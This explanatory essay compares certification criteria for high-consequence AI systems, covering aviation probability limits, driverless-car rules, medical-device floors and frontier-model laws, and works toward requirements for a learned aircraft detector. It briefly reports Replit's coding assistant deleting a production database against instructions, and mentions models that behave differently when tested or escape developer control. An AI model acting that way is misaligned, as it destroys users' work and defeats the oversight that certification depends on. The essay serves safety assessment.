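# Certification criteria for AI systems with catastrophic failure modes

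## What certification decides, and why average performance is not enough

In certification, an outside party decides, before a product goes into use, whether it is safe enough. The certificate records that decision for one design and for stated uses. An airliner's design needs a certificate before airlines may fly passengers in it, and a maker who later alters the design must repeat at least part of the process. Medical devices, cars and nuclear reactors go through their own versions of certification, under names such as approval or licence. The rules, bodies and procedures behind the decision make up a certification regime.

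Some products can fail so badly that good performance the rest of the time does not make up for it. Regulators have long dealt with such products in aviation and nuclear power. They now face AI systems of the same kind: software that keeps aircraft from colliding, driverless cars, and general-purpose models that could help someone cause mass harm.

### Who decides, and when

The company seeking a certificate, called the applicant, supplies most of the evidence. The certifier judges that evidence and grants, refuses or later withdraws the certificate. In American aviation the certifier is a government agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Elsewhere governments appoint other bodies as certifiers. Roughly 52 organisations are appointed for medical devices in the EU, according to Tech.eu's *Scarlet raises $50M Series B to accelerate AI medical device certification* (2026). One of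 them, Scarlet, specialises in software and AI. Its reviewers read a manufacturer's technical documentation and decide whether the product may go on sale. The manufacturer pays Scarlet a subscription.

A test laboratory measures how a system behaves and leaves the decision about certification to others. For example, the German certifier TÜV SÜD has agreed to accept evidence from QuantPi, whose software describes an AI system's behaviour with statistical guarantees and confidence limits. TÜV SÜD still has to judge whether the results are good enough for the machine in question.

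A certifier needs legal authority as well as skill. The British Standards Institution now assesses high-risk biometric systems by the procedure in the EU's AI Act, but it does not yet hold the official designation, so its assessment only helps companies prepare for a formal one, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The Act requires outside assessment for only some high-risk systems. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites legal scholarship finding that providers largely certify themselves.

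Liability applies after someone has been harmed and sues, when a court decides whether the maker has to pay. For most products, the prospect of paying gives makers a strong reason to take care. It is a much weaker safeguard against catastrophes, because money does not bring back the dead and a company cannot pay more than it has, so beyond some size of disaster the threat stops growing. Recalls also come after a product is in use. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for example, can investigate cars already on the road and require their makers to recall them. Certification puts the burden of proof on the applicant before the public bears the risk. Levy and Perl propose combining certification with liability. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the conditions of use, a statistical test would check the system against both, and the developer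 would carry more of the responsibility from the start.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and what counts as passing

A catastrophic failure is one whose harm is so severe that the regime does not let benefits elsewhere offset it. Each regime defines that severity in its own words. The FAA's guidance on aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets the threshold at two deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. A failure that kills one passenger can therefore be classified as hazardous, the next category down. Canada's regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA refused because the change would have departed from industry practice and the European definition, as it explains in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that accompanies the guidance.

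An acceptance criterion is the stated requirement that the evidence must meet for the system to pass. It means little without an operating domain, the set of conditions in which the certifier allows the system to work, such as weather, speeds, places and permitted actions. A camera that finds other aircraft in daylight may be useless after dark, so a certificate for daylight use does not cover use at night.

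Many regimes also ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The UN's new rules for driverless vehicles ask for one. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with a single bright-line performance metric, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists the parts of a safety case as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The European Commission says fully automated vehicle systems are too complex for performance tests alone, so manufacturers must also document that the systems are free of unreasonable risk throughout their lifetime.

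A UN vehicle forum approved the driverless rules in June 2026, but one part is still pending. It is a draft regulation under a 1958 agreement by which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. According to the United Nations notification (2026), it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

### Two systems and a million decisions

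Two hypothetical versions of a component that detects nearby aircraft each make a million decisions about whether one is near. System A makes 10,000 errors, all of them minor. Each time, it warns of an aircraft that is not there, and the pilot looks, sees nothing and flies on. System B makes 1,000 errors, of which 999 are also false warnings. In the remaining error, it fails to report an aircraft on a collision course, and the two aircraft collide.

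Suppose that in a trial of a million decisions, system A is right 99% of the time with no catastrophic failures, while system B is right 99.9% of the time but has at least one. Judging by accuracy alone favors B, but B fails any criterion that allows no catastrophic failures in the trial. Such a criterion is called non-compensatory because good results elsewhere cannot make up for failing it. Meeting it is not enough to certify A, since a million decisions may be far too few to show that A's catastrophic failures are rare enough.

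*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of how developers evaluate AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. A success rate counts a formatting error and a deleted file as equal failures. One of the paper's examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

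The example shows the difference between average-case assessment, which measures how well a system does on the inputs it usually meets, and worst-case assessment, which estimates how bad the outcome can get and how likely the bad outcomes are. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety work needs worst-case assessment because a system with an excellent average can conceal rare and severe failures. When a few rare events cause most of the harm, the average of ordinary results does not measure that harm. Removing all 999 of B's false warnings would therefore not weaken the case against B.

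### Three forms of decision rule

A certifier has to turn the evidence into a yes or a no, and one way is a weighted average. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes one for driverless cars. For every traffic scenario $s$ in the operating domain, the assessor multiplies the car's exposure to the scenario $e_s$, the probability of a crash in it $p_s$ and the severity of the consequences $c_s$, and adds up the products:

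$$R = \sum_s e_s \, p_s \, c_s$$

The regulator can then ask whether $R$ is lower than the risk from a good human driver. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calls this test positive risk balance.

If a minor error counts as 1 and a catastrophic one as $w$, A scores 10,000 and B scores $999 + w$, with lower being better. B wins as long as $w$ is below 9,001. A larger weight gets B rejected in favour of A, but it only increases the number of false warnings that count as much as one collision. At $w = 100{,}000$, B scores 100,999 and would still beat a third system with 110,000 false warnings and no collisions.

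Removing safety from the overall score does not by itself solve this problem. Rabanser and colleagues remove it and treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. But their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its mean severity, with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If each false warning counts as a mild violation and the collision as a severe one, A scores 0.9975 and B scores about 0.99975. B again ranks above A despite the collision, because the most severe violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. To prevent this, the constraint has to apply to the catastrophic class alone.

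Aviation's second form of rule does that by limiting the probability of each class of harm. In the FAA's scheme, minor failures may be "probable", major ones must be "remote", hazardous ones "extremely remote" and catastrophic ones "extremely improbable", which the agency interprets as on the order of one per billion flight hours or less. If the limit for our two detectors were one missed collision course per 100 million decisions, B's observed rate of one in a million would be a hundred times too high, regardless of how many false warnings it avoided.

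A probability limit still uses an average. The FAA takes the number of times engineers expect a failure to occur over the entire life of every airplane of the type and divides it by the total hours those airplanes will fly. If a failure occurs once in a thousand hours of a rare kind of weather, and that weather fills only a millionth of all flying time, the failure averages out at one in a billion hours and meets the limit. An applicant can therefore average one kind of harm over all exposure to it. Uneventful hours count in the applicant's favour because the airplane could have crashed in them. But the applicant cannot offset that harm with other benefits, such as saved fuel, fewer false alarms or lives saved elsewhere.

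The third form is an outright veto, which an applicant cannot avoid by showing that a failure is very unlikely. In its guidance, the FAA tells designers to assume that any single element of a system will fail during any one flight, "regardless of its probability", and to ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. When the agency extended its rules in 2024 to the way systems affect an airplane's structure, Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator asked it to exclude single failures that an applicant had shown to be extremely improbable. The FAA refused, saying this would reduce safety. Its guidance allows narrow exceptions for failures that do catastrophic damage only in conditions that are themselves extremely remote, and for failures so physically implausible that the agency agrees they will never happen.

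Vetoes suit requirements that a certifier can check by examining the design. "This system will never cause a collision" would be a poor veto, because nobody could demonstrate it and no aircraft would pass. This is a good reason to use the second and third forms together, as the FAA does. It requires that no single failure be catastrophic and that every catastrophic failure condition also be extremely improbable.

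### The case for allowing the trade

If driverless cars would save lives on balance, people die while the certifier waits for better evidence about a rare failure. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) treats this as perhaps the strongest argument against ethics research that might slow automation, and offers several replies. Total deaths could fall while deaths among cyclists rise, and society might not accept that. People may also refuse a net gain in safety that comes with a particularly frightening risk, as they do with nuclear power. The benefits were also still speculative when the paper appeared.

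The point about fear is the weakest of these, because it explains why a public might refuse the trade without showing that the refusal is right. A better reason is that the cyclists would bear a new risk so that other people could be safer. The trade is also difficult in practice, because to make it honestly a certifier needs to know both the size of the everyday benefit and the probability of the catastrophe. Ordinary use soon reveals the benefit, but the probability is the number everyone knows least about, and the applicant has an interest in a low estimate. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred can reverse the conclusion about whether the trade is worthwhile.

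Regulators tend not to let good average performance offset an unreasonable risk, though they have not ruled it out. NHTSA acts on a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, and according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), it has not historically considered whether the vehicle is safer on balance. Under the UN rules, an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and its maker must also demonstrate that it poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

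### Why learned systems make this harder

A learned system's behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that programmers wrote. Conventional certification relies heavily on written rules. Developers connect each software function to a documented requirement and test that the software meets it, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. Nobody wrote down how a trained detector tells a distant aircraft from a bird, so there is no line of code to trace back to a requirement. The certifier therefore has to examine the training data and validation methods as well as the software.

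Training usually reduces the average error over a set of examples, so a situation that appears once in a million examples has very little effect on the result. Unusual weather or a half-failed sensor may be that rare, and may also cause the detector to miss an aircraft. Small changes to ordinary inputs can matter too. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which trivial changes to the wording or format of a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20%.

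Retraining to remove one error can change the whole model, so the update may introduce another error in a situation that the old version handled well. In a conventional program, by contrast, an engineer who corrects one function can often show which other functions the change affects. Developers still want to update often. Flok Health, a customer of Scarlet's, wants to release upgrades to its medical device twice a month, but approval of a minor update usually takes six to eight months, according to Tech.eu.

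Aviation regulators have not settled how to certify AI systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and had not yet responded to public comments as of September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. General-purpose models are even further from certification. Navaie points out that their possible inputs are effectively unlimited, and that the field lacks the accident statistics and well-defined failure modes that make a figure like aviation's meaningful.

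### The steps of a certification

For a system like the aircraft detector, the work runs roughly in this order:

1. The certifier writes the acceptance criterion: which failures count as catastrophic, how rare they must be, and in what operating domain.
2. Engineers work back from that limit on the whole aircraft to what the learned component must achieve.
3. The applicant and the certifier calculate how much testing would show that the component achieves it, and how much no feasible amount of testing could show.
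4. The applicant builds a safety case around the test results. A general-purpose model, which has no single defined task, needs a different sort of case.
5. The certifier checks whether anyone fabricated or withheld evidence and, if the system might recognise a test and behave differently in it, decides how far to believe the results.
6. The certifier grants or refuses the certificate, attaches conditions, and withdraws it if later experience undermines the case.

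## Writing the acceptance criterion

A certifier starts by deciding what would count as passing. "Accidents must be very unlikely" is too vague, because an applicant and a certifier could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the system had passed. A usable criterion specifies which harm it covers, how much of that harm is tolerable, and whether to count it per hour, per flight or per patient. Some regulators have set a number for each class of harm or compared the system with a person, while others have set separate minimum scores or described the outcomes that must not happen.

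### A number for each class of harm

In the FAA's guidance on airliners, each step up in severity lowers the permitted probability by a factor of 100.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability | Average per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some extra routine work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less |
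| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less |

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. It therefore wanted all system-related catastrophes together to happen less than once in ten million hours. Checking this total by analysing every hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an airliner had at most a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of the total. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable.

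The limit makes sense only if an aircraft has roughly a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, as assumed. An aircraft with a thousand, each exactly at its limit, could have a catastrophe every million hours, which is the accident rate from all causes that the British started with. Engineers can list the ways a hydraulic system fails, but nobody has a complete list for a general-purpose AI model, so limiting the probability of each known failure would not limit the total probability of catastrophe.

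To calculate the average, the applicant describes a typical flight of the airplane type, including its length and phases. Engineers work out the probability of the failure condition on such a flight, average it over many flights because an undetected fault can persist from one to the next, and divide by the flight's length in hours. A failure condition with a probability of 5 in a billion on a flight of two and a half hours has an average probability of 2 in a billion per hour. That is twice the limit, but it could still pass. Data on how often components fail are rarely precise, so the FAA allows up to a factor of three when it interprets "on the order of".

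The FAA also requires applicants to divide the probability of a failure that matters only during landing by one hour, even if the flight lasts ten. Dividing by ten would make the failure look ten times rarer than it is for the people landing. Applicants should usually treat the conditions an airplane is designed for, such as flying in cloud, as certain to occur. They may use a small probability for some rarer conditions, such as the strongest gusts in the design rules, which the FAA puts at one in 100,000 flight hours.

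The FAA separately bans designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, and it counts several failures as one if the applicant cannot show that they are independent. Two detectors trained on the same images might miss the same aircraft for the same reason, so installing both would not by itself satisfy the rule.

Another rule deals with faults that can stay hidden for more than one flight. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a hidden fault has a probability of 4 in 1,000, and the other failure needed for a catastrophe has a probability of 2.5 in 10 million on a given flight. Multiplying them gives one in a billion, which is within the overall limit. The design still does not comply, because the probability of the hidden fault may not exceed 1 in 1,000, however reliable the other part is.

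The FAA can refuse an applicant who meets every numerical requirement. It treats a good calculation as some evidence, though not necessarily enough, and it will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### A comparison with a careful driver

The UN rules for driverless vehicles compare their safety with that of a human driver. Draft UN Regulation No. 185, the part still pending, requires safety "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" and freedom from unreasonable risk. The UN vehicle forum voted for the text on 24 June 2026. UN News expected it to enter into force about a month later, but under the UN notification countries can object until 30 January 2027. If the regulation is not blocked by then, it will take effect immediately, except in countries that have rejected it or chosen not to apply it yet.

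Neither requirement has an obvious pass mark. Sidley says the accompanying global rules aim to keep any remaining risk below the "unreasonable" level, which leaves open where that level lies. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum, which is hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). China's delegate said her country's own regulation would add more detailed provisions.

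Governments have been working out in separate guidance how to apply the comparison with a careful driver. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* contains an amendment that treats the careful driver as a general concept. Each manufacturer would explain how it applies the concept and allows for differences between countries. It could compare its system with a reference driver, such as a mathematical model of a person, check the system against a specification of how a careful driver behaves, or do both. No approach would be presumed better. According to UNECE, the United Kingdom submitted a shorter proposal along these lines on 31 May 2026. The guidance as a whole was still a draft, with more restructuring expected before a meeting in September, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

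This flexibility is reasonable because careful driving in Oslo in January differs from careful driving in Sydney, and because a manufacturer can tune its system to a single fixed test. But it also lets the applicant choose the standard its system is judged against. Mutual recognition of approvals would then let a manufacturer get approval from an authority that accepts a convenient definition of a careful driver and sell the vehicle elsewhere.

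Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, found that this choice can change the result. They studied UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule on automated lane-keeping that also refers to a competent and careful driver and supplies two mathematical models of one. The models help assessors decide which crashes a human could have prevented. They took 38 near-crashes recorded in American cars. In each, another vehicle cut in sharply and the driver braked in time. They then simulated each event without the driver's braking and let the models respond instead.

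The threshold model simulates a driver who starts to perceive a cut-in when the other car strays 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, takes 1.15 seconds to react, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. This simulated driver generally braked later than the human drivers had, and crashed in three of the 38 events. The fuzzy-logic model, which grades danger on a continuous scale, generally braked much earlier than the humans. A manufacturer whose car crashed in one of the three situations where the threshold model did could cite that model and call the crash unpreventable, although a real driver had prevented it. The same car might fail if it were judged against the fuzzy-logic model.

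The humans' perfect record is partly due to how the researchers chose the events. They studied near-crashes and excluded distracted drivers and drivers who steered out of danger, so the study does not show that people generally drive better than the models. It does show that two official models of the same careful driver can give different results for the same event. The regulation gives no reason for the threshold model's settings.

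A criterion that compares a driverless car with a human driver also needs to specify when the comparison begins. On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who ran into the street near her school in Santa Monica, California. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that she had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, whereas a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14, according to its peer-reviewed model. That comparison begins when the child comes into view, but a careful driver might already have been going slower than 17 miles per hour outside a school at drop-off time, with a double-parked car blocking the view. Even if everyone accepts Waymo's figures, a criterion that does not specify the starting point cannot settle whether the taxi drove carefully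 enough. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools.

### Separate floors

Medical regulators often set minimum scores for different kinds of error. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first medical device to win US authorisation to make a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes in primary care clinics and compared the system's results with those of an expert reading centre.

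Before the trial, the investigators set thresholds for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom the system clears). Sensitivity had to exceed 85% and specificity 82.5%. The system achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

Accuracy alone would have been a poor test. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a system that clears everyone is 90% accurate and misses every patient who needs treatment. Averaging sensitivity and specificity would also hide missed cases. A system that catches 75% of the sick and clears 99% of the healthy averages 87%, but it misses a quarter of the sick. With separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity, that system fails because its sensitivity is too low, however few false alarms it gives.

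The trial also shows that a floor needs a rule about uncertainty. The best estimate of sensitivity was above the 85% floor, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the system would have failed a criterion that required the whole interval to be above the floor. Certifiers should therefore state in advance whether the best estimate or the lower end of the interval has to be above the floor, especially for rare failures, where the interval can be far wider.

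A floor of 85% still allows the system to miss about one sick patient in seven. That may be reasonable in screening, because the disease usually progresses slowly and patients come back for another examination. The same miss rate would be unacceptable in a system that detects aircraft on a collision course. Separate floors stop one kind of error from offsetting another, but someone still has to set each floor to suit the harm that error could cause.

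### Defined outcomes

For general-purpose AI models, lawmakers have mostly defined which catastrophes count and left developers to set the acceptance threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

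The law applies its casualty threshold to each incident separately, so a model could contribute to 2,000 deaths across a hundred incidents of 20 deaths each without any of them reaching it. Information the model provides does not count if people can already find it in much the same form from other public sources. The law also gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material". The state does not certify models before release, but large developers must publish their own thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and explain how they assess that risk.

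Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to define tiers for each serious risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A tier for biological weapons might begin where a model could guide a novice through the steps that now require an expert. For some risks a company may use another kind of criterion, but tiers are compulsory for mass-casualty weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it must add a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.

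The Code requires companies that sign it to commit to a criterion in writing. But each company writes the criterion by which it will be judged, and two companies can set the same tier at very different levels of capability. Companies define the tiers by capability because they lack accident statistics. An evaluator can test whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous task, but cannot estimate how often someone would use that help to kill people. A capability tier therefore limits risk only if the company has set it at the right level.

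### Whether a better average is enough

The choice among these forms matters most when a system would do good overall but still cause harm that a stricter criterion would have prevented. In *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Groves (2017) argue against waiting for much safer driverless cars. They modelled many possible futures and compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The early policy saved more lives over the long term in every future they modelled, in many cases more than half a million. Early cars prevented some deaths immediately, and experience on the road helped later cars improve faster.

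Suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year and driverless cars could take over a tenth of the driving. If those cars were only 10% safer, they would prevent 400 deaths a year. A certifier who waited five years for a better car would allow 2,000 deaths that the existing car would have prevented, and those deaths matter just as much even though nobody can identify the victims.

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) accepts that driverless cars should be at least as safe as human drivers on average, but argues that this is not enough. One reason is that nobody can measure the average well when the decision has to be made. The US rate is about one death per 74 million miles, so the one to three million miles that each robotaxi company claimed at the time provided almost no evidence about fatal crashes. Waymo has since reported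 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. At the human rate, there would be fewer than two deaths on average over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would be weak evidence about the death rate. Injuries are more common, so their rate can be measured sooner. But a good injury record may not predict a low death rate, particularly if one faulty software update can cause a cluster of severe crashes across the whole fleet.

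The choice of human drivers for the comparison can also make a self-driving system look safer than it is. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A new robotaxi that drives on city streets in good weather should not be judged safer than humans just because the human average includes rural roads, snow and twelve-year-old cars. Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy", in which a company makes a car safer by adding automatic emergency braking. It then adds self-driving software that makes the car more dangerous, but not by enough to cancel the benefit of the brakes. The car is safer than the average vehicle, but it would be safer still with a human driving. They cite an analysis of one driving-automation feature that estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off.

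Better data could solve these measurement problems. Kalra and Groves assume the car really is safer, so they could accept every one of these corrections. The deeper disagreement is about cases where everyone knows the average has improved.

Koopman and Widen object that an average can hide a transfer of risk. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, a net saving of 900 lives. A 2020 ethics report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user face increased risk, even if total harm falls. Taken literally, this rule would bar the vehicle and lose the 900 lives. The rule is easier to defend if it means that the manufacturer must fix the danger to pedestrians before selling the vehicle widely, although people will die during that delay too.

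They also object to excusing negligent driving because of a good record elsewhere, writing that a person who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". The comparison suits a court, which judges one act after the fact, better than a certifier, which sets a policy for millions of journeys. States license human drivers knowing that some of them will run red lights. But if every car runs the same software, one mistake can recur across the whole fleet, and correcting it once can protect everyone. A certifier can therefore reasonably ask more of a fleet than of any one driver, at least when the mistake is recognisable and a correction is practical.

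Waymo's trouble with school buses is a current example. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In January 2026, after the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded at least 19 violations by Waymo's cars, the company pointed out that none had caused a collision. It said it was "confident that our safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers", according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026).

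The acceptance criterion has to cover everything the vehicle depends on, including people. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A criterion that covered only the driving software might miss this mistake, even though the software relied on the assistant.

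Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. NHTSA opened a further inquiry on 9 November 2026 because most of the violations happened after the date Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. These cars might have passed a test of average safety throughout. Under a separate requirement to stop for school buses, they would have failed until the fix worked, giving Waymo a strong reason to make it work sooner.

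Kalra and Groves are right that refusing a safer system leads to avoidable deaths, and certifiers should estimate how many before they refuse. But average safety should be one requirement among several. Certifiers can reasonably add limits on the risk to groups that did not choose it, and on serious violations that the manufacturer can correct. A certifier who adds a limit should be ready to say how many deaths from delay it would justify. The phrase "unreasonable risk" may be popular because that number is uncomfortable to publish.

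### Who should set the number

Levy and Perl want a public authority, rather than engineers, to decide how much risk is acceptable. Before testing begins, the authority would publish its limit on the probability of failure and the range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, within which the system has to keep working. Engineers would only estimate an upper bound on the failure rate and compare it with the limit. Levy and Perl liken the limit to a speed limit, which reflects a decision to accept some accidents in return for mobility.

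The main advantage is that a developer could not choose the limit after seeing its own results. People affected by the system could also dispute the limit without understanding the software. At present, a developer can make the same judgement privately when it decides a model is good enough to release.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that a system can comply with the certificate and still be dangerous if the authority leaves an important hazard out of the range of disturbances. They also acknowledge that no major jurisdiction has yet held the public deliberation they call for. They point out that AI is moving into work where people used to rely on instinct, such as emergency response, and that this work has no agreed failure rate and no accident record from which to derive one.

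The two jobs seem hard to keep apart in their own example, a camera system for automatic braking. They split the permitted risk among hazards such as glare and a scratched lens, and weight each hazard by how often the car meets it. Suppose the limit is one failure per billion hours and the lens is scratched during a thousandth of all driving. While the lens was scratched, the system could fail at 500 times the limit and still use only half of the permitted risk. Whoever estimates the weights is therefore also deciding how much danger to allow for people who cross in front of a car with a scratched lens.

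Levy and Perl's limit and test also use different units. They take their limit of one in a billion per hour from aviation, but their test estimates the probability that the system misclassifies a disturbed image. A camera system that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 classifications an hour. If a single error could be catastrophic, the limit per image would have to be about 36,000 times stricter than the limit per hour. To set a meaningful number, an authority needs engineers to tell it how often the system makes a decision and how many errors in a row it takes to cause a crash.

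Aviation's limit also mixed values with engineering. Levy and Perl describe it as the product of decades of expert deliberation and public commitment. According to the FAA, the limit came from a rough accident rate, a rough guess at the share caused by aircraft systems, and an assumption that there were no more than a hundred ways to fail. The deliberation may have come later, as regulators saw that the limit worked alongside their other rules. An authority can therefore start with an imperfect number, as long as it publishes the assumptions behind it and revises them when engineers find errors in them. The authority should make the final decision on how much risk is acceptable, and the applicant should not be able to change the limit or the weights.

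### A criterion for the aircraft detector

For the component that detects other aircraft, a certifier could combine several of these forms:

- **Catastrophic failure:** a collision that happens because the airplane's protection against collisions did not respond to another aircraft in time. The limit is one per billion flight hours.
- **Single failures:** no single failure may lead to a collision. A missed aircraft counts as a failure even if no part has broken.
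- **False warnings:** the detector may give false warnings in no more than 2% of its decisions, and a low rate earns no credit towards the limit on collisions.
- **Operating domain:** daylight, outside cloud. Only hours flown in these conditions count towards the average.
- **Uncertainty:** the 95% upper bound on each rate has to be within its limit. A best estimate within the limit is not enough.

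Systems A and B both pass the requirement on false warnings, with rates of 1% and about 0.1%. The million decisions in A's trial do not show that A meets the limit on collisions, because that limit applies to flight hours and to the protection of the whole airplane. However well A performs, the airplane needs another safeguard that still works when A misses an aircraft, because otherwise a single miss could cause a collision.

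## Deriving requirements for the learned component

A limit on collisions per flight hour is of little use as a target when engineers train a detector. They need to know what share of approaching aircraft the detector may miss. That share depends on how often another aircraft comes dangerously close and on what else would prevent a collision after a miss.

### From flight hours to encounters

Suppose the airplane has a dangerous encounter once in 100,000 flight hours, meaning that another aircraft is on a collision course and the two will collide unless the airplane's protection responds in time. This rate is an assumption, as are the figures for the backup below. In a billion hours the airplane would have 10,000 such encounters. The criterion allows one collision in that time, so detection and backup together may fail in one encounter in 10,000:

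$$\frac{10^{-9}\ \text{collisions per hour}}{10^{-5}\ \text{encounters per hour}} = 10^{-4}\ \text{failures per encounter}$$

A detector with no backup would have to meet the limit of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters alone. A fairly ordinary backup might fail in 1 encounter in 100. If its failures are unrelated to the detector's, the detector may miss 100 times as many encounters, or 1 in 100, because 1/100 × 1/100 is 1/10,000.

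The multiplication works only if the two fail independently. Suppose instead that 10% of the detector's failures have a cause that also defeats the backup, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Take 1,000 encounters that the detector has missed. The backup fails in 100 of them for the shared reason and in 1% of the other 900, which adds 9 more. It therefore fails in 10.9% of the cases where the airplane needs it, although it still fails only 1% of the time when nothing has gone wrong with the detector. The detector's limit becomes

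$$\frac{10^{-4}}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01} = \frac{10^{-4}}{0.109} \approx 9.2 \times 10^{-4}$$

or about 9.2 encounters in 10,000, which is eleven times stricter than before.

A more reliable backup would hardly help. If its own failure rate fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the detector's limit would rise only from 9.2 to 9.9 in 10,000, because the shared failures would remain. Halving the shared failures to 5% would raise the limit to nearly 17 in 10,000. An applicant with money for one improvement should usually spend it on making the two safeguards more different.

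If the applicant knows of a shared cause, such as low sun blinding both safeguards, it has to change the design whatever the calculated probability, because the FAA bans catastrophic single failures. The 10% is better understood as an allowance for shared causes that nobody has found yet, and a certifier should ask where the figure came from. Running the backup on encounters that the detector missed would measure it directly, but a good detector misses very few.

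The encounter rate should be questioned in the same way. If the airplane moves to busier airspace and has ten times as many dangerous encounters, every limit on the same detector becomes ten times stricter. The change of unit from decisions to encounters also matters. System B, the detector from the earlier example, missed one aircraft in a million decisions, but most of those decisions concerned empty sky. If its trial contained only one aircraft on a collision course, its miss rate per encounter was 100 percent, far above a limit of 1 in 100.

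### From an encounter to a single image

A camera takes many pictures during one encounter, so engineers still need a limit for each picture. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through this step for a different aircraft system, which warns the crew if they are taxiing into a prohibited area. The system uses a forward-facing camera and a trained network to detect "no entry" signs. Most of the paper's safety figures come from an earlier assessment of the same system.

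1. The engineers rate the harm. Pilots are already looking out for the signs, so a lost or wrong warning counts as minor, and the limit is one per 1,000 flight hours.
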